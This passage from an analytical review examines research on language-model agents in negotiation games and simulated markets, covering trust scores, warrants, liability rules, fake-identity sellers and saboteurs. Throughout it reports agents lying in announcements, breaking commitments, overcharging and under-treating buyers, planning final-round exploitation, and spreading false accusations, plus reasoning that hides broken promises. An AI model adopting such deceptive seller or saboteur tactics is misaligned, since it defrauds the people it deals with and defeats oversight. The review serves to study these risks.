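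The 44% figure probably overestimates deliberate lying. Bhandary and colleagues counted every mismatch as a lie, but an agent might change its mind between turns for good reasons, such as losing its army. The experiment also had few runs, and its prompts misdescribed how agents could restore natural resources. Still, the results show that a channel full of unreliable statements can change what a group does and sometimes help it avoid the worst outcome.

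### Whether tracking trust restores cooperation

Bhandary and colleagues gave agents a simple record of how truthful each neighbour had been. In runs with declarations, this reduced total collapses from 13% to zero but left the overall rate of false declarations almost unchanged.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in a setting closer to business. Five parties negotiated a project with five open issues, such as its budget and location, and a deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail and gave plausible reasons for blocking them. Every negotiation had at least one deal that all four honest parties could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote. The same parties held 20 different negotiations. After each one, every agent updated its private trust scores for the others and carried only those scores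 into the next.

By the fifth negotiation of the main experiment, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of their assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Agreement improved when the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the agreement rate rose by as much as 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately under its best scoring method but benefited less. Its agreement rate rose by at most 16 points, with no significant gain in the main experiment.

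The advice alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Sarker and colleagues gave agents the same advice with random or identical trust scores, agreement did not rise significantly. In another test, they gave Grok agents the advice along with scores that other Grok agents had produced without it. In one of two sets of negotiations, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the other agents had calculated the scores. The agents that produced the scores therefore had enough information to reach more deals but hadn't used it.

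Negotiations usually failed by one vote. An honest party would propose a deal that every honest party could accept, but one of them would vote against it in the hope of better terms. The saboteur also voted against it, leaving the deal with three votes instead of four. In the main experiment, this happened in around 90% of the failed negotiations among Gemini agents that tracked trust, and in up to 48% of those among Grok agents. The party holding out usually knew who the saboteur was, but almost never realized that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

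Sarker and colleagues concentrated on these two models because trust scores could do little to help the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4-Mini already reached agreement in about 95% of negotiations without trust scores, though the GPT agents sometimes accepted deals that were worse than no deal.

Tracking trust had a much larger effect in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025; MAS stands for multi-agent system). Twenty GPT-4o mini agents met in pairs, rated each other in words and numbers, passed on gossip, and decided whether to stay connected to each partner. In one of the three scenarios, an investment, an agent proposed how to split the proceeds, received money that then doubled, and chose whether to keep to the agreed split.

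| Scenario | Ratings and gossip | Ratings only | Gossip only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 93% | 90% | 46% | 9% |
| Voluntary energy saving | 85% | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| Investment | 98% | 96% | 26% | 17% |

The table gives the rate of cooperation at the end of each experiment. Ratings accounted for most of the effect on cooperation, and gossip added little. About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, so it may have done little to warn agents about bad partners.

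The two studies differ in what an agent can do once it distrusts another. In the negotiations, the honest parties had to keep meeting the saboteur, and they could use their knowledge only by working out a better way to vote. In Ren and colleagues' study, agents could drop a partner, which takes much less reasoning. Agents with bad reputations ended up isolated, and cooperative ones formed clusters. A buyer agent that can choose among many sellers is closer to the agents in the second study.

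Ren and colleagues' results may still overstate the effect of reputation. Their system repeatedly asked agents to consider how others saw them, which could encourage good behaviour even without the threat of losing partners. The agents also kept one identity throughout, whereas a seller that can open a new account for almost nothing would escape the isolation that kept these agents cooperative.

### What a private plan says about intent

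The finding that most commitment breaking was premeditated depends on what agents wrote in their private plans. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation "self-reported", because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its choice.

The prompts also made it easy to follow a plan through. They instructed each agent to maximise its payoff and to state its intended action and public announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. They also showed the agent its plan again before the final choice, so an agent that had written "announce cheap, order expensive" might order the expensive dish partly to stay consistent with what it had written.

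An earlier experiment had different results. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in single rounds of the same six games. They assigned each agent an announcement instead of letting it write one, and did not ask for a plan beforehand. Agents departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Another model, GPT-5.1, then read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures and rated how clearly each agent acknowledged breaking its promise. For most of the nine models, most of the reasoning contained no acknowledgement at all.

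The two results are compatible. An agent that must write down what it will say and do has to mention both, while one that only has to choose an action can ignore an announcement it never wrote. The experiments also used different models. But the contrast means that a log without signs of a scheme is weak evidence that an agent kept its word. A company that wants to catch broken promises should compare statements with actions instead of searching the reasoning for words like "deceive".

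Written plans help distinguish misrepresentation from a change of mind. In *When Agents Lie*, the prompt for the public announcement included the agent's own private plan. An agent that planned to order the expensive dish but announced the cheap one therefore had grounds to know its statement was false, however that statement was produced. If an agent announced its real plan and then changed its mind, it broke a commitment but did not misrepresent anything.

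Counting in this way changes the results for some models. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT announced an action other than the one it planned in about 20% of cases. In nearly all of those cases, it then took the announced action, so the announcement was misleading when made but turned out to be accurate. GPT broke its commitments at a rate of 29%, mostly in cases where the announcement had been sincere.

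### How far the games resemble a service contract

A seller agent that promises to run a job on its best model and then uses a cheaper one has broken a commitment, as has a diner who announces the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one. But the seller has a clearer reason to lie, because its promise can win it the job. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish is each diner's best choice whatever the others order, so a false promise shouldn't change what a calculating opponent orders. The incentive to make false promises may therefore be stronger in a service market than in most of these games.

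Lies are also harder to detect in a service market. In *When Agents Lie*, players saw every action after each round, and Claude stopped making false promises in the Diner's Dilemma right after the first round's actions were revealed. A buyer of a contract summary sees only the summary. If the buyer never learns which model wrote it, a seller that lied about the model is not exposed and has no reason to become more honest.

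Other differences could make real agents more honest than the players. The games had no contracts, refunds or legal penalties, and the instructions told agents to maximise their own payoff without asking them to be truthful. A company could ask its agents to be truthful, although a dishonest company could reuse the games' instructions. Shi and colleagues warn against using their deception rates as estimates for deployed systems.

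The investment scenario in Ren and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a paid service, because one side hands over money trusting a promise the other can break. Agents completed the investment as agreed 17% of the time without reputations and 98% of the time with them. But the investor could count the money it got back and rate its partner accordingly. A buyer that can't tell a good contract summary from a bad one might give both sellers the same rating, and would then have no reason to stop using the one that broke its promise.

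## Simulated markets in which only the seller knows the quality

A buyer that cannot judge quality may still learn something from the seller's prices, earlier dealings or a deposit the seller could lose. Two studies from 2026 tested whether these protect buyers in markets where language models both buy and sell. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for an expert service, such as a repair. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online marketplace for goods.

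### A repair market in numbers

In Erlei and Meub's market, four seller agents compete for four buyer agents, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer has a problem that is big or small with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. The buyer gains 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays either way. Sellers post a price for each treatment. Each buyer then either picks a seller and accepts whatever treatment and bill that seller gives, or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

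A seller can cheat by under-treating (using the cheap treatment on a big problem), over-treating (using the expensive treatment on a small one), or overcharging (giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one). Overcharging is the clearest misrepresentation, because the bill lists a treatment the buyer never received. Buyers learn their payoff after each round, so they can tell when a problem went unsolved, but not when they were over-treated or overcharged.

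Erlei and Meub compared a free market to markets under two other sets of rules. Under verifiability, the buyer sees which treatment it received, so the seller cannot overcharge. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem, so it cannot under-treat.

Theory predicts what happens in each market if sellers care only about money and buyers know it. In the free market, a seller earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. Buyers expect only half their problems to be solved, so a visit is worth 5 minus the price to them. Because prices are whole numbers, they enter only at a price of 3 or less. Under verifiability, a seller can use its prices to show that it has no reason to cheat. If it charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, it earns 1 from either. Under liability, competition pushes the price to 5 for any treatment, and the seller's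 profit of 3 on small problems outweighs its loss of 1 on big ones.

| Rules | Predicted price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain per customer | Income of the whole market per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 3 for any treatment | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 for cheap, 7 for expensive | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 for any treatment | 5 | 1 | 24 |

The predictions are the same for a 16-round market, because the agents know when it will end and can reason backwards from the last round.

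The researchers also varied the sellers' objective, which was the same for every seller in a market. Default sellers received no objective. Self-interested sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, fair sellers to aim only for fairness between themselves and the buyer, and a fourth group to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller.

### A single round

Erlei and Meub ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of rules and objective. Each seller decided how it would treat and bill every buyer before knowing which buyers would come, so the results include sellers' intentions even where nobody traded.

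The free market broke down. Default sellers asked an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and they always intended to provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. A buyer could expect to lose 3 on such a deal, and none entered the market. Self-interested sellers behaved in much the same way.

Buyers also avoided the fair sellers, who planned almost no fraud apart from some over-treatment. Their average prices were 4 and 8, so a buyer would have gained between 2 and 4 on average, more than the 1.6 from staying out. But buyers couldn't tell these sellers from dishonest ones. Only the joint-payoff sellers attracted buyers, by charging so little that they lost money.

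Under verifiability, the buyers read prices poorly. Self-interested sellers charged 5 and 9, which gave them the same profit on both treatments, in line with theory, but no buyer entered. Default sellers charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every buyer entered. An under-treated buyer in that market could expect a gain of only 1, less than it would have received by staying out. The buyers seem to have looked for low prices without considering the sellers' incentives. They still did well to avoid the self-interested sellers, many of whom also planned to cheat.

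Under liability, every buyer entered the market, whatever the sellers' objective. Default and self-interested sellers charged about 8 for either treatment, which left the buyer with 2 and the seller with about 4, instead of the predicted 5 and 1. Liability restored trade and quality but did not make the service cheap. The simulation enforced liability perfectly by removing the option to under-treat, whereas a real buyer would have to prove that the seller had not solved the problem.

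### Trade recovered and fraud continued

Erlei and Meub then left out liability and ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination. In half the combinations, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, but they never saw other buyers' experiences.

The paper compares the results with those of Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, who had people play nearly the same game in 2011. The table shows the human results next to those of the default GPT-5.1 sellers.

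| Rules over 16 rounds | People: buyers who traded | People: big problems under-treated | GPT-5.1: buyers who traded | GPT-5.1: big problems under-treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market, anonymous sellers | 73% | 73% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Free market, recognisable sellers | 85% | 64% | 88% | 87% |
| Verifiability, anonymous sellers | 88% | 53% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Verifiability, recognisable sellers | 93% | 36% | 99.5% | 99% |

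In the free market, few buyers accepted the first offers from self-interested sellers. Trade recovered because the sellers undercut one another's prices, and almost all buyers took part from the fourth round. The sellers still under-treated every big problem and overcharged at least 95% of the time.

Many buyers would have been better off staying out. In the free market with anonymous default sellers, they paid an average of 4.66 for a treatment that could solve only the half of their problems that were small. Their expected gain was about 0.34, or about 1.0 when sellers were recognisable, compared with the 1.6 available outside the market. Under verifiability with anonymous sellers, the average price fell to 2.70 and the expected gain rose to 2.30, so buying made sense even though the sellers left every big problem unsolved. Participation is therefore a poor measure of honesty, since it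 reached 98.5% in a market where no buyer with a big problem received the right treatment.

Verifiability and recognisable sellers together halved the human sellers' under-treatment rate, from 73% to 36%, but barely changed the default agents' rate. The comparison is not exact, because a human seller without customers received 1.6 while a seller agent received nothing. Even when agent buyers could recognise a seller that had failed them, they kept returning if the price was low. Trade was also more concentrated among agents than among people. In the free market with anonymous default sellers, a seller with any customers had three of the four buyers on average, about twice as many as in the human market.

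Adding a sentence about fairness to the prompt had a far larger effect than verifiability or recognisable sellers. Sellers given this sentence under-treated at most 5% of big problems, but over-treated between 25% and 39% of small ones. In the verifiable markets they earned more than the default sellers, at 0.85 to 1.15 per round compared with 0.69 to 0.87. However, they never competed with dishonest sellers, so these profits don't show that honesty would survive such competition.

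### Why the income comparisons are unreliable

Some of the paper's income results look surprising. With self-interested sellers in the free market, recognisable identities seemed to reduce the market's income from 15.2 to 9.8 per round. With anonymous default sellers, verifiability seemed to reduce income from 14.6 to 8.0.

These differences may come from the mix of problems. Half the problems should have been small, but the reported incomes fit the reported behaviour only if small problems made up from about 40% to 73% of treated buyers' problems, depending on the condition. The cheap treatment solves small problems, so a market with more small problems earns more even if the sellers behave no better.

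If the mix were even and behaviour stayed the same, the self-interested sellers' market would earn about 10.1 with anonymous sellers and 10.8 with recognisable ones. The default sellers' market would earn about 10.7 without verifiability and 11.9 with it. Both rules would then raise income slightly instead of lowering it. The rates of trade and fraud are safer evidence because they don't depend on the mix in this way.

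### A marketplace with optional warrants

TruthMarketTwin replaces services with goods and lets sellers back their claims with a deposit. Ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A high-quality item costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. The platform fixes these prices according to the advertised quality, so a seller can raise its margin only by misrepresenting an item's quality.

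| What the seller does | Seller's margin | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | 4 | 4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | 1 | 1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | 6 | −4 |
| Does the same with a warrant and forfeits it | −2 | 3 |

Buyers discovered the true quality after each purchase and rated the seller up or down. In half of the experiment, sellers could also attach a warrant of 8 to a high-quality claim. A cheated buyer could then pay 1 to challenge the claim and collect the 8.

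If buyers challenge a share p of the false claims that carry a warrant, each such claim earns the seller 6 − 8p on average. An honest high-quality sale earns 4, so lying is less profitable when p is greater than one quarter.

This threshold applies to a single item, but a seller has a budget of 18 per round, enough to make four high-quality items or nine low-quality ones. Four honest sales earn 16, while nine false claims earn 54 − 72p. If deposits don't use up the same budget, buyers must challenge about 53% of false claims before honest selling earns more per round. This should be possible in the simulation, since a cheated buyer knows it was cheated and gains 7 by challenging.

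Sellers can avoid the risk by leaving the warrant off. Lei and colleagues show that warrants could still separate honest from dishonest claims if buyers refused to buy anything advertised as high quality without one. Honest sellers would post the deposit, expecting to get it back, and dishonest ones would find no customers. In the simulation, however, buyers had ample money and bought every item listed, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings or a missing warrant.

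### Fewer false sales, but no forfeited deposits

Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. The table gives the averages per run.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality items sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality items sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |

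False sales fell by about 70%, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. But only about 18% of the buyers' extra gain came from avoiding false claims, and most came from additional genuine high-quality items. Sellers spent about 64% of their production budgets with ratings alone, compared with 92% when warrants were available. Buyers bought everything on offer, so buyer distrust cannot explain the unspent money. The rise in trade therefore reflects how much sellers chose to produce and provides little evidence about trust.

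It is also unclear how the warrants reduced lying. The reported profits are exactly what the sales would have produced if no seller had forfeited a deposit, so either sellers left warrants off their false claims, buyers did not challenge the false claims that had warrants, or the totals omit the penalties. The threat of a penalty may have been enough to deter sellers, but the instructions in the warrant market also spelled out what a seller would lose if a buyer challenged a false claim, and this text alone could have made sellers more cautious. Giving sellers the same text in a market where buyers could not collect the deposit would have helped to separate the two explanations.

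GPT-4o sellers made about 46 false claims per run, far fewer than the 900 they would have made if they were interested only in profit. Because every item sold, each seller could have profited from nine false claims per round. Buyers also had good reason to trust claims of high quality, since only about 17% were false and buying the items was worthwhile as long as fewer than half were.

However, the baseline varies widely. In a separate count of seller behaviour under ratings alone, Lei and colleagues report an average of 131.6 false listings per run, nearly three times as many, and don't explain the difference.

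### What sellers said they would do in the last round

During the ratings-only markets, Lei and colleagues asked every seller about five ways of exploiting a reputation system. The agents didn't remember these interviews, so the questions could not influence their later choices. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would disappear, all the sellers said they would switch to low quality. In response to another question, they said 63% of the time that they would abandon a bad record and return under a new identity. They chose to exploit buyers' ignorance in the opening rounds 43% of the time.

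The unanimous answer was a response to a hypothetical question with two options, but the paper treats it as a plan to exploit the final round. The identity question described sellers as having many bad reviews from past fraud, whether or not they did. Another question was whether they would build a reputation by cutting prices, which the market's rules did not allow.

The sellers' actions didn't match their answers about the last round. Low-quality production was highest in the first round, at about 48 items, and then stayed between 10 and 13 items per round. If all ten sellers had switched completely to low quality at the end, they could have made 90. However, the sellers discussed deception more in their written reasoning during the last three rounds. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before the sellers left the site, so the risk of cheating near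 the end is real. But GPT-4o's answers are weak evidence of how large that risk is among agents.

### False sales fell when sellers could talk

In another set of runs, sellers could message one another, and the researchers started the conversation with bad news. One message was about higher platform fees, another about rivals' price cuts, and a third about a loan payment due in seven days. The table shows the average number of false sales per run.

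| Opening message | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants gave little protection against false claims after the price-war message. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes profits and makes honesty less attractive, but the platform kept prices fixed, so the sellers' real margins never changed. At most, the message changed how the sellers interpreted the market. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only five runs per condition and the runs differed widely.

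The ratings-only column is harder to reconcile with the main comparison. Without messages between sellers, there were 45.8 false sales per run with ratings alone. With messages, there were fewer than 10 in all three conditions, which is lower than the 14.0 with warrants and no messages. If financial pressure had any effect, it should have increased cheating. Conversation may have made sellers more honest, but the researchers did not test conversation without bad news. An appendix passage also says that sellers could talk in the main comparison, which contradicts the main text.

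Warrants raised buyers' gains by 91% in the main comparison, but by only 7% to 11% in the runs with messages, where ratings were already working well. The benefit of a warrant in this simulation therefore depends mostly on how dishonest the sellers would be without it, and that level of dishonesty was very unstable.

### The earlier test with human buyers

TruthMarketTwin builds on a marketplace experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report that seller agents in this experiment deceived buyers, and that deposits backing sellers' claims limited the deception. According to Lei and colleagues, language models ran the sellers, and the deposits also raised honest sellers' profits.

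*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same researchers, describes an experiment of almost the same size, with 250 participants and 5,208 rounds. It may be the same experiment, but here the sellers were seven scripted bots. For example, one always cheated, and another sold high-quality products for two rounds before cheating. The bots could not become honest in response to a penalty, so the working paper is better evidence about buyers than about sellers.

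The human buyers valued the deposits. Goods with a warrant cost 12 instead of 10 but sold more often than other goods. They first sold about 3.3 rounds earlier than goods without a warrant in the same market, and about 1.8 rounds earlier than goods in a market with ratings alone. A deposit could therefore help a new seller without ratings. TruthMarketTwin could not test this benefit because everything in it sold.

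Total sales in the warrant market were 11.4% lower than with ratings alone, and buyers gained less. The researchers had raised the price of goods with a warrant by 20% without giving buyers more money, so buyers could afford up to a sixth fewer items. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to win the deposit. These challenges failed and lost them only their fee, because the simulation decided every case correctly. A real arbitrator would sometimes decide such cases wrongly. According to the draft, there were fewer false claims in the warrant market too, but this result still needs a statistical test.

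### How much depends on the instructions and the model

Both simulations made dishonesty profitable by design, so they show how particular models respond to that incentive, not how often real markets reward dishonesty. Default GPT-5.1 sellers under-treated nearly every big problem, while GPT-4o sellers passed up most chances to lie.

The instructions may explain part of this difference. Erlei and Meub called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", told sellers in the markets without liability that they had no legal obligation to solve a buyer's problem, and asked them to find a strategy. Lei and colleagues told sellers that their only goal was profit and that they could advertise any quality. An ordinary company might instead tell its agent not to mislead customers.

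*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction to be honest on four models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Seller agents wrote product listings after seeing some of a product's true features and their rivals' listings, and the researchers checked every added claim against the full product record. Even with the instruction, 63% to 80% of the added claims were unsupported when sellers were under pressure to compete. Rewording the instruction helped little. The main exception was a warning that false claims would damage the seller's reputation. It cut the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini under one kind of pressure, but left it above 70% for the other two models.

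Some of these claims may be guesses rather than deliberate lies, because the sellers hadn't seen every true feature. Even so, when Yang and colleagues showed four language models acting as buyers an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, the buyers chose the one with the invented feature at least 80% of the time.

### When nobody can prove the quality

A warrant or liability rule requires someone to establish what the seller delivered. In both marketplace experiments with warrants, the simulation did this without error. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the need for proof by basing a seller's rating on complaints alone.

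Their penalty ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, a threshold set above the rate at which customers mistakenly complain about honest sellers. Above that threshold, a seller's rating falls in proportion to the extra complaints, and it falls faster for highly rated sellers because buyers examine their claims less closely. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, while the other penalties tested reduced their sales by 4% to 11%.

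The penalty alone reduced dishonest sellers' sales but barely changed what they wrote. False claims became much less common only when the researchers also added a note to the seller's prompt each time its rating fell, asking it to reconsider what it had changed. With a version that kept the lesson in memory, the rate of false claims fell by around 60 percentage points for the two models that invented the most claims, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A marketplace can lower a seller's rating, but the seller's provider controls the prompt and may not want to add the note.

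Complaints also have to be informative. Yang and colleagues calculate that the protection collapses when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. Complaint rates are likely to be this close for a credence service such as the contract summary.

Warrants have the same problem. If buyers in TruthMarketTwin could prove only one false claim in ten, the deposit would have to exceed 20, two and a half times the item's price, for a single honest sale to earn more than a dishonest one.

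## Simulated markets with fake identities, saboteurs and manipulative sellers

In the markets described so far, sellers chose whether to cheat, and their honesty varied so much that it was hard to isolate what cheating does to a market. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting dishonest agents and varying their number or methods. Such experiments show how buyers respond and how much trade continues, but not how often real sellers would cheat.

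### A used-car market with one owner behind many accounts

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 seller accounts and 12 buyers over 50 steps. A single deceptive seller ran 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the accounts, and honest sellers ran the rest. The deceiver's accounts appeared independent, which makes it a fake-identity (Sybil) seller.

Only the seller knew whether a car was in poor, fair, good or mint condition. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer and a mint one $50,000. The deceiver sold only poor cars, described them as being in better condition, and wrote the listings for each of its accounts in a different style. At each step, a buyer saw up to five randomly chosen listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and could bid on one or pass.

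Buyers learned a car's true condition after buying it and could then upvote or downvote the seller. The rating was the share of upvotes among the last ten votes the seller received. When a fake account's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new account rated 0.8. Any reputation system is weaker when sellers can replace a badly rated account this easily.

Nine fake accounts took 10% to 17% of the revenue, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. They would have taken roughly three-quarters if buyers had chosen at random. Three fake accounts took less than 5%.

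However, bids fell from about 10 per step with three fake accounts to about 6 with nine. If the deceiver's cars sold at average prices, it won between 0.6 and 1 of those six bids. The market therefore lost about four to seven bids for each one that went to the deceiver. Much of the harm was lost trade, which a platform would miss if it tracked only the money buyers paid to frauds.

Distrust may not explain all of the lost trade, because each fake account replaced an honest seller, reducing their number from nine to three. Karten and colleagues attribute the fall in bids to buyers passing on suspicious listings, which probably explains part of it. If each account listed one car, a buyer who saw five of the twelve would still see at least one from an honest seller about 84% of the time, yet only half of the buyers bid. A market with three honest sellers and no fake ones would have helped to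 separate the two causes.

The deceiver's small share of revenue also understates what buyers lost. A buyer who pays $46,000 for a car gains $4,000 if it is really mint but loses $41,000 if it is a poor car described as mint, which is more than the gain from ten good purchases. With six fake accounts in the market, Gemini buyers lost heavily on average, even though most of their money went to honest sellers.

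Ratings could have helped buyers more if buyers had used them consistently. Honest sellers' ratings stayed nearly perfect, while those of the fake accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The researchers also ran markets with hidden ratings but reported results only for markets with visible ratings, so it is unclear how much protection the ratings gave.

### Making buyers more sceptical

Karten and colleagues then prompted buyers to be more sceptical. They warned buyers that some sellers misrepresent their cars, listed the usual price range for each condition, and told them to weigh the description, the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six fake accounts and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%. Buyers went from heavy losses to almost breaking even, and the number of bids stayed about the same.

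The steady number of bids matters because suspicion could easily have driven buyers away from honest sellers as well. But the researchers report this comparison for only one buyer model and one number of fake accounts. The price list may have helped as much as the warning. It lets a buyer spot an overpriced car, but not a poor car whose price fits its false description.

They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, through reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly took part in the market, and training strengthened behaviour that raised a combined score for detecting fake accounts, buyers' gains and the health of the market. One trained buyer shopped alongside 11 untrained ones, and the number of fake accounts rose from three to about seven as the trained buyer improved.

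The trained buyer's detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and its rate of buying from fake accounts was 11%. The small rise in detection may be mostly noise, since the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training. A buyer could also avoid every fake account by refusing every car. The trained buyer bought between 17% and 33% of the honest cars, which may not mean it was overcautious, because it could buy only one car per step and would usually have seen several honest ones.

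Each market setting was run only three times, so chance could explain the differences between buyer models. The trained model ranked first among 20 models on the paper's overall score, but that score also includes a separate simulation of price wars, so the ranking is weak evidence that the model detects fraud well.

### Eighteen traders and a growing number of saboteurs

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), the saboteurs broke deals instead of misdescribing goods. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each needed unit it consumed, so a one-for-one swap left each side 2 points better off. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

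The agents could talk freely and remembered how each partner had behaved, but they could trade only with their neighbours in a network. They were prompted to maximise their own gains and told that they had no obligation to cooperate. The saboteurs followed a fixed program and cheated on every deal. Four joined at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151, so that by the end they made up 16 of the 34 agents.

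Ng and Shen compared seven mechanisms with a market in which agents could only talk. The table shows the average gain per honest agent.

| Mechanism | How it works | Points per round with no saboteurs (rounds 1–50) | Points per round with 16 saboteurs (rounds 151–200) | Total over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the swap | 7.2 | 8.1 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents see public ratings, drop neighbours and request new ones | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1,352 |
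| Regulator | A program fines and suspends agents that break its rules | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | No formal mechanism | 6.4 | 5.7 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign terms with a penalty of 6 for breaking them | 5.4 | 5.7 | 1,130 |
| Public ratings | Everyone sees a score based on past deals | 5.7 | 5.1 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to file, and a guilty party pays 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 852 |
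| Private punishment | An agent pays 1 to take 3 from another | 3.8 | 3.2 | 685 |

The market with talk alone did not collapse. Honest agents earned only 11% less per round when saboteurs made up almost half the market than when there were none. Memory probably limited the damage. The saboteurs kept their identities, unlike the deceiver in the used-car market, so an agent could permanently avoid a partner after one bad deal.

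This may also explain why public ratings didn't help, although they restored cooperation in the experiment by Ren and colleagues. Agents in that experiment rarely cooperated without ratings, while these agents already traded well and kept their own records of partners.

Complaints and private punishment did badly even before the first saboteur arrived. Ng and Shen suggest that agents were unwilling to pay to punish cheats. But if nobody had punished anyone, the result should have resembled the market with talk alone, where agents earned much more. Honest agents may have punished one another, or the extra decisions may have distracted them from trading. Each mechanism ran only once, so chance may also explain some of the ranking.

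### How mediation protected a trade

Before trading began, agents proposed and voted on rules for what the mediator should do if both parties handed it a trade and if only one did. It could complete the swap on the offered terms, split the difference between the two sides' offers, or cancel the trade. When both parties used the mediator, neither could cheat. It charged no fee, so an honest agent gave up nothing by using it.

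Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Compared with the market that had only talk, honest agents earned 41 more points in the first 50 rounds and 124 more in the last 50. The advantage therefore grew with the number of saboteurs, but protection against them didn't account for all of it.

Ng and Shen report no cheating in the remaining 42.2% of trades and suggest that the option of mediation deterred it. But the saboteurs followed a fixed program, so nothing could have deterred them. Either honest agents avoided all direct deals with them, or the count leaves out deals that went wrong.

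Honest agents gained more in the mediated market than in the market with talk alone, even though it had a third fewer trades (8,330 compared with 12,563). Contracts reduced trade much further, to 2,717 trades. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and they broke 21% of those that came due, despite the penalty.

Mediation worked so well partly because all units of the goods were of equal quality, so guaranteed delivery removed the whole risk. In the contract-summary example, a mediator could hold the fee until the summary arrived, but it couldn't tell whether the summary was correct. Somebody would still have to determine the quality, as with the warrants that Lei and colleagues tested. Mediation therefore remedies broken commitments but, on its own, does little about false claims of quality.

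### Saboteurs that spread suspicion

In the second phase, Ng and Shen attacked the mediated market with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3 and could talk persuasively. They wrote six versions of the saboteurs' prompt, revising it after each attempt. The first version raised honest agents' gains by 14% compared with the fixed-program saboteurs. Ng and Shen suggest these saboteurs added useful trade. The next four versions lowered gains by 2.4% to 6.7%, and the last lowered them by 13.3%.

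In the last version, the saboteurs mentioned real trades while adding accusations about other agents' motives, and also sent many attractive offers they didn't intend to honour. Honest agents could check the trades in a public record, but not the motives. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367, a drop of 28.5%. False statements about third parties can damage trust between agents that have never cheated each other.

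Honest agents still gained in every round. Their gains dipped when new saboteurs arrived but recovered within 10 to 20 rounds, as agents learned whom to avoid or used the mediator. Ng and Shen conclude that saboteurs can disrupt mediation without making it fail.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and the first and last versions had effects of about the same size in opposite directions, so chance may account for much of either. Their definition of a robust mechanism requires comparing it with the market without a mechanism under the same attack, but they did not run that comparison. The market with talk alone had survived the simpler saboteurs, so it might have survived these too.

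### Sellers with false credentials and invented popularity

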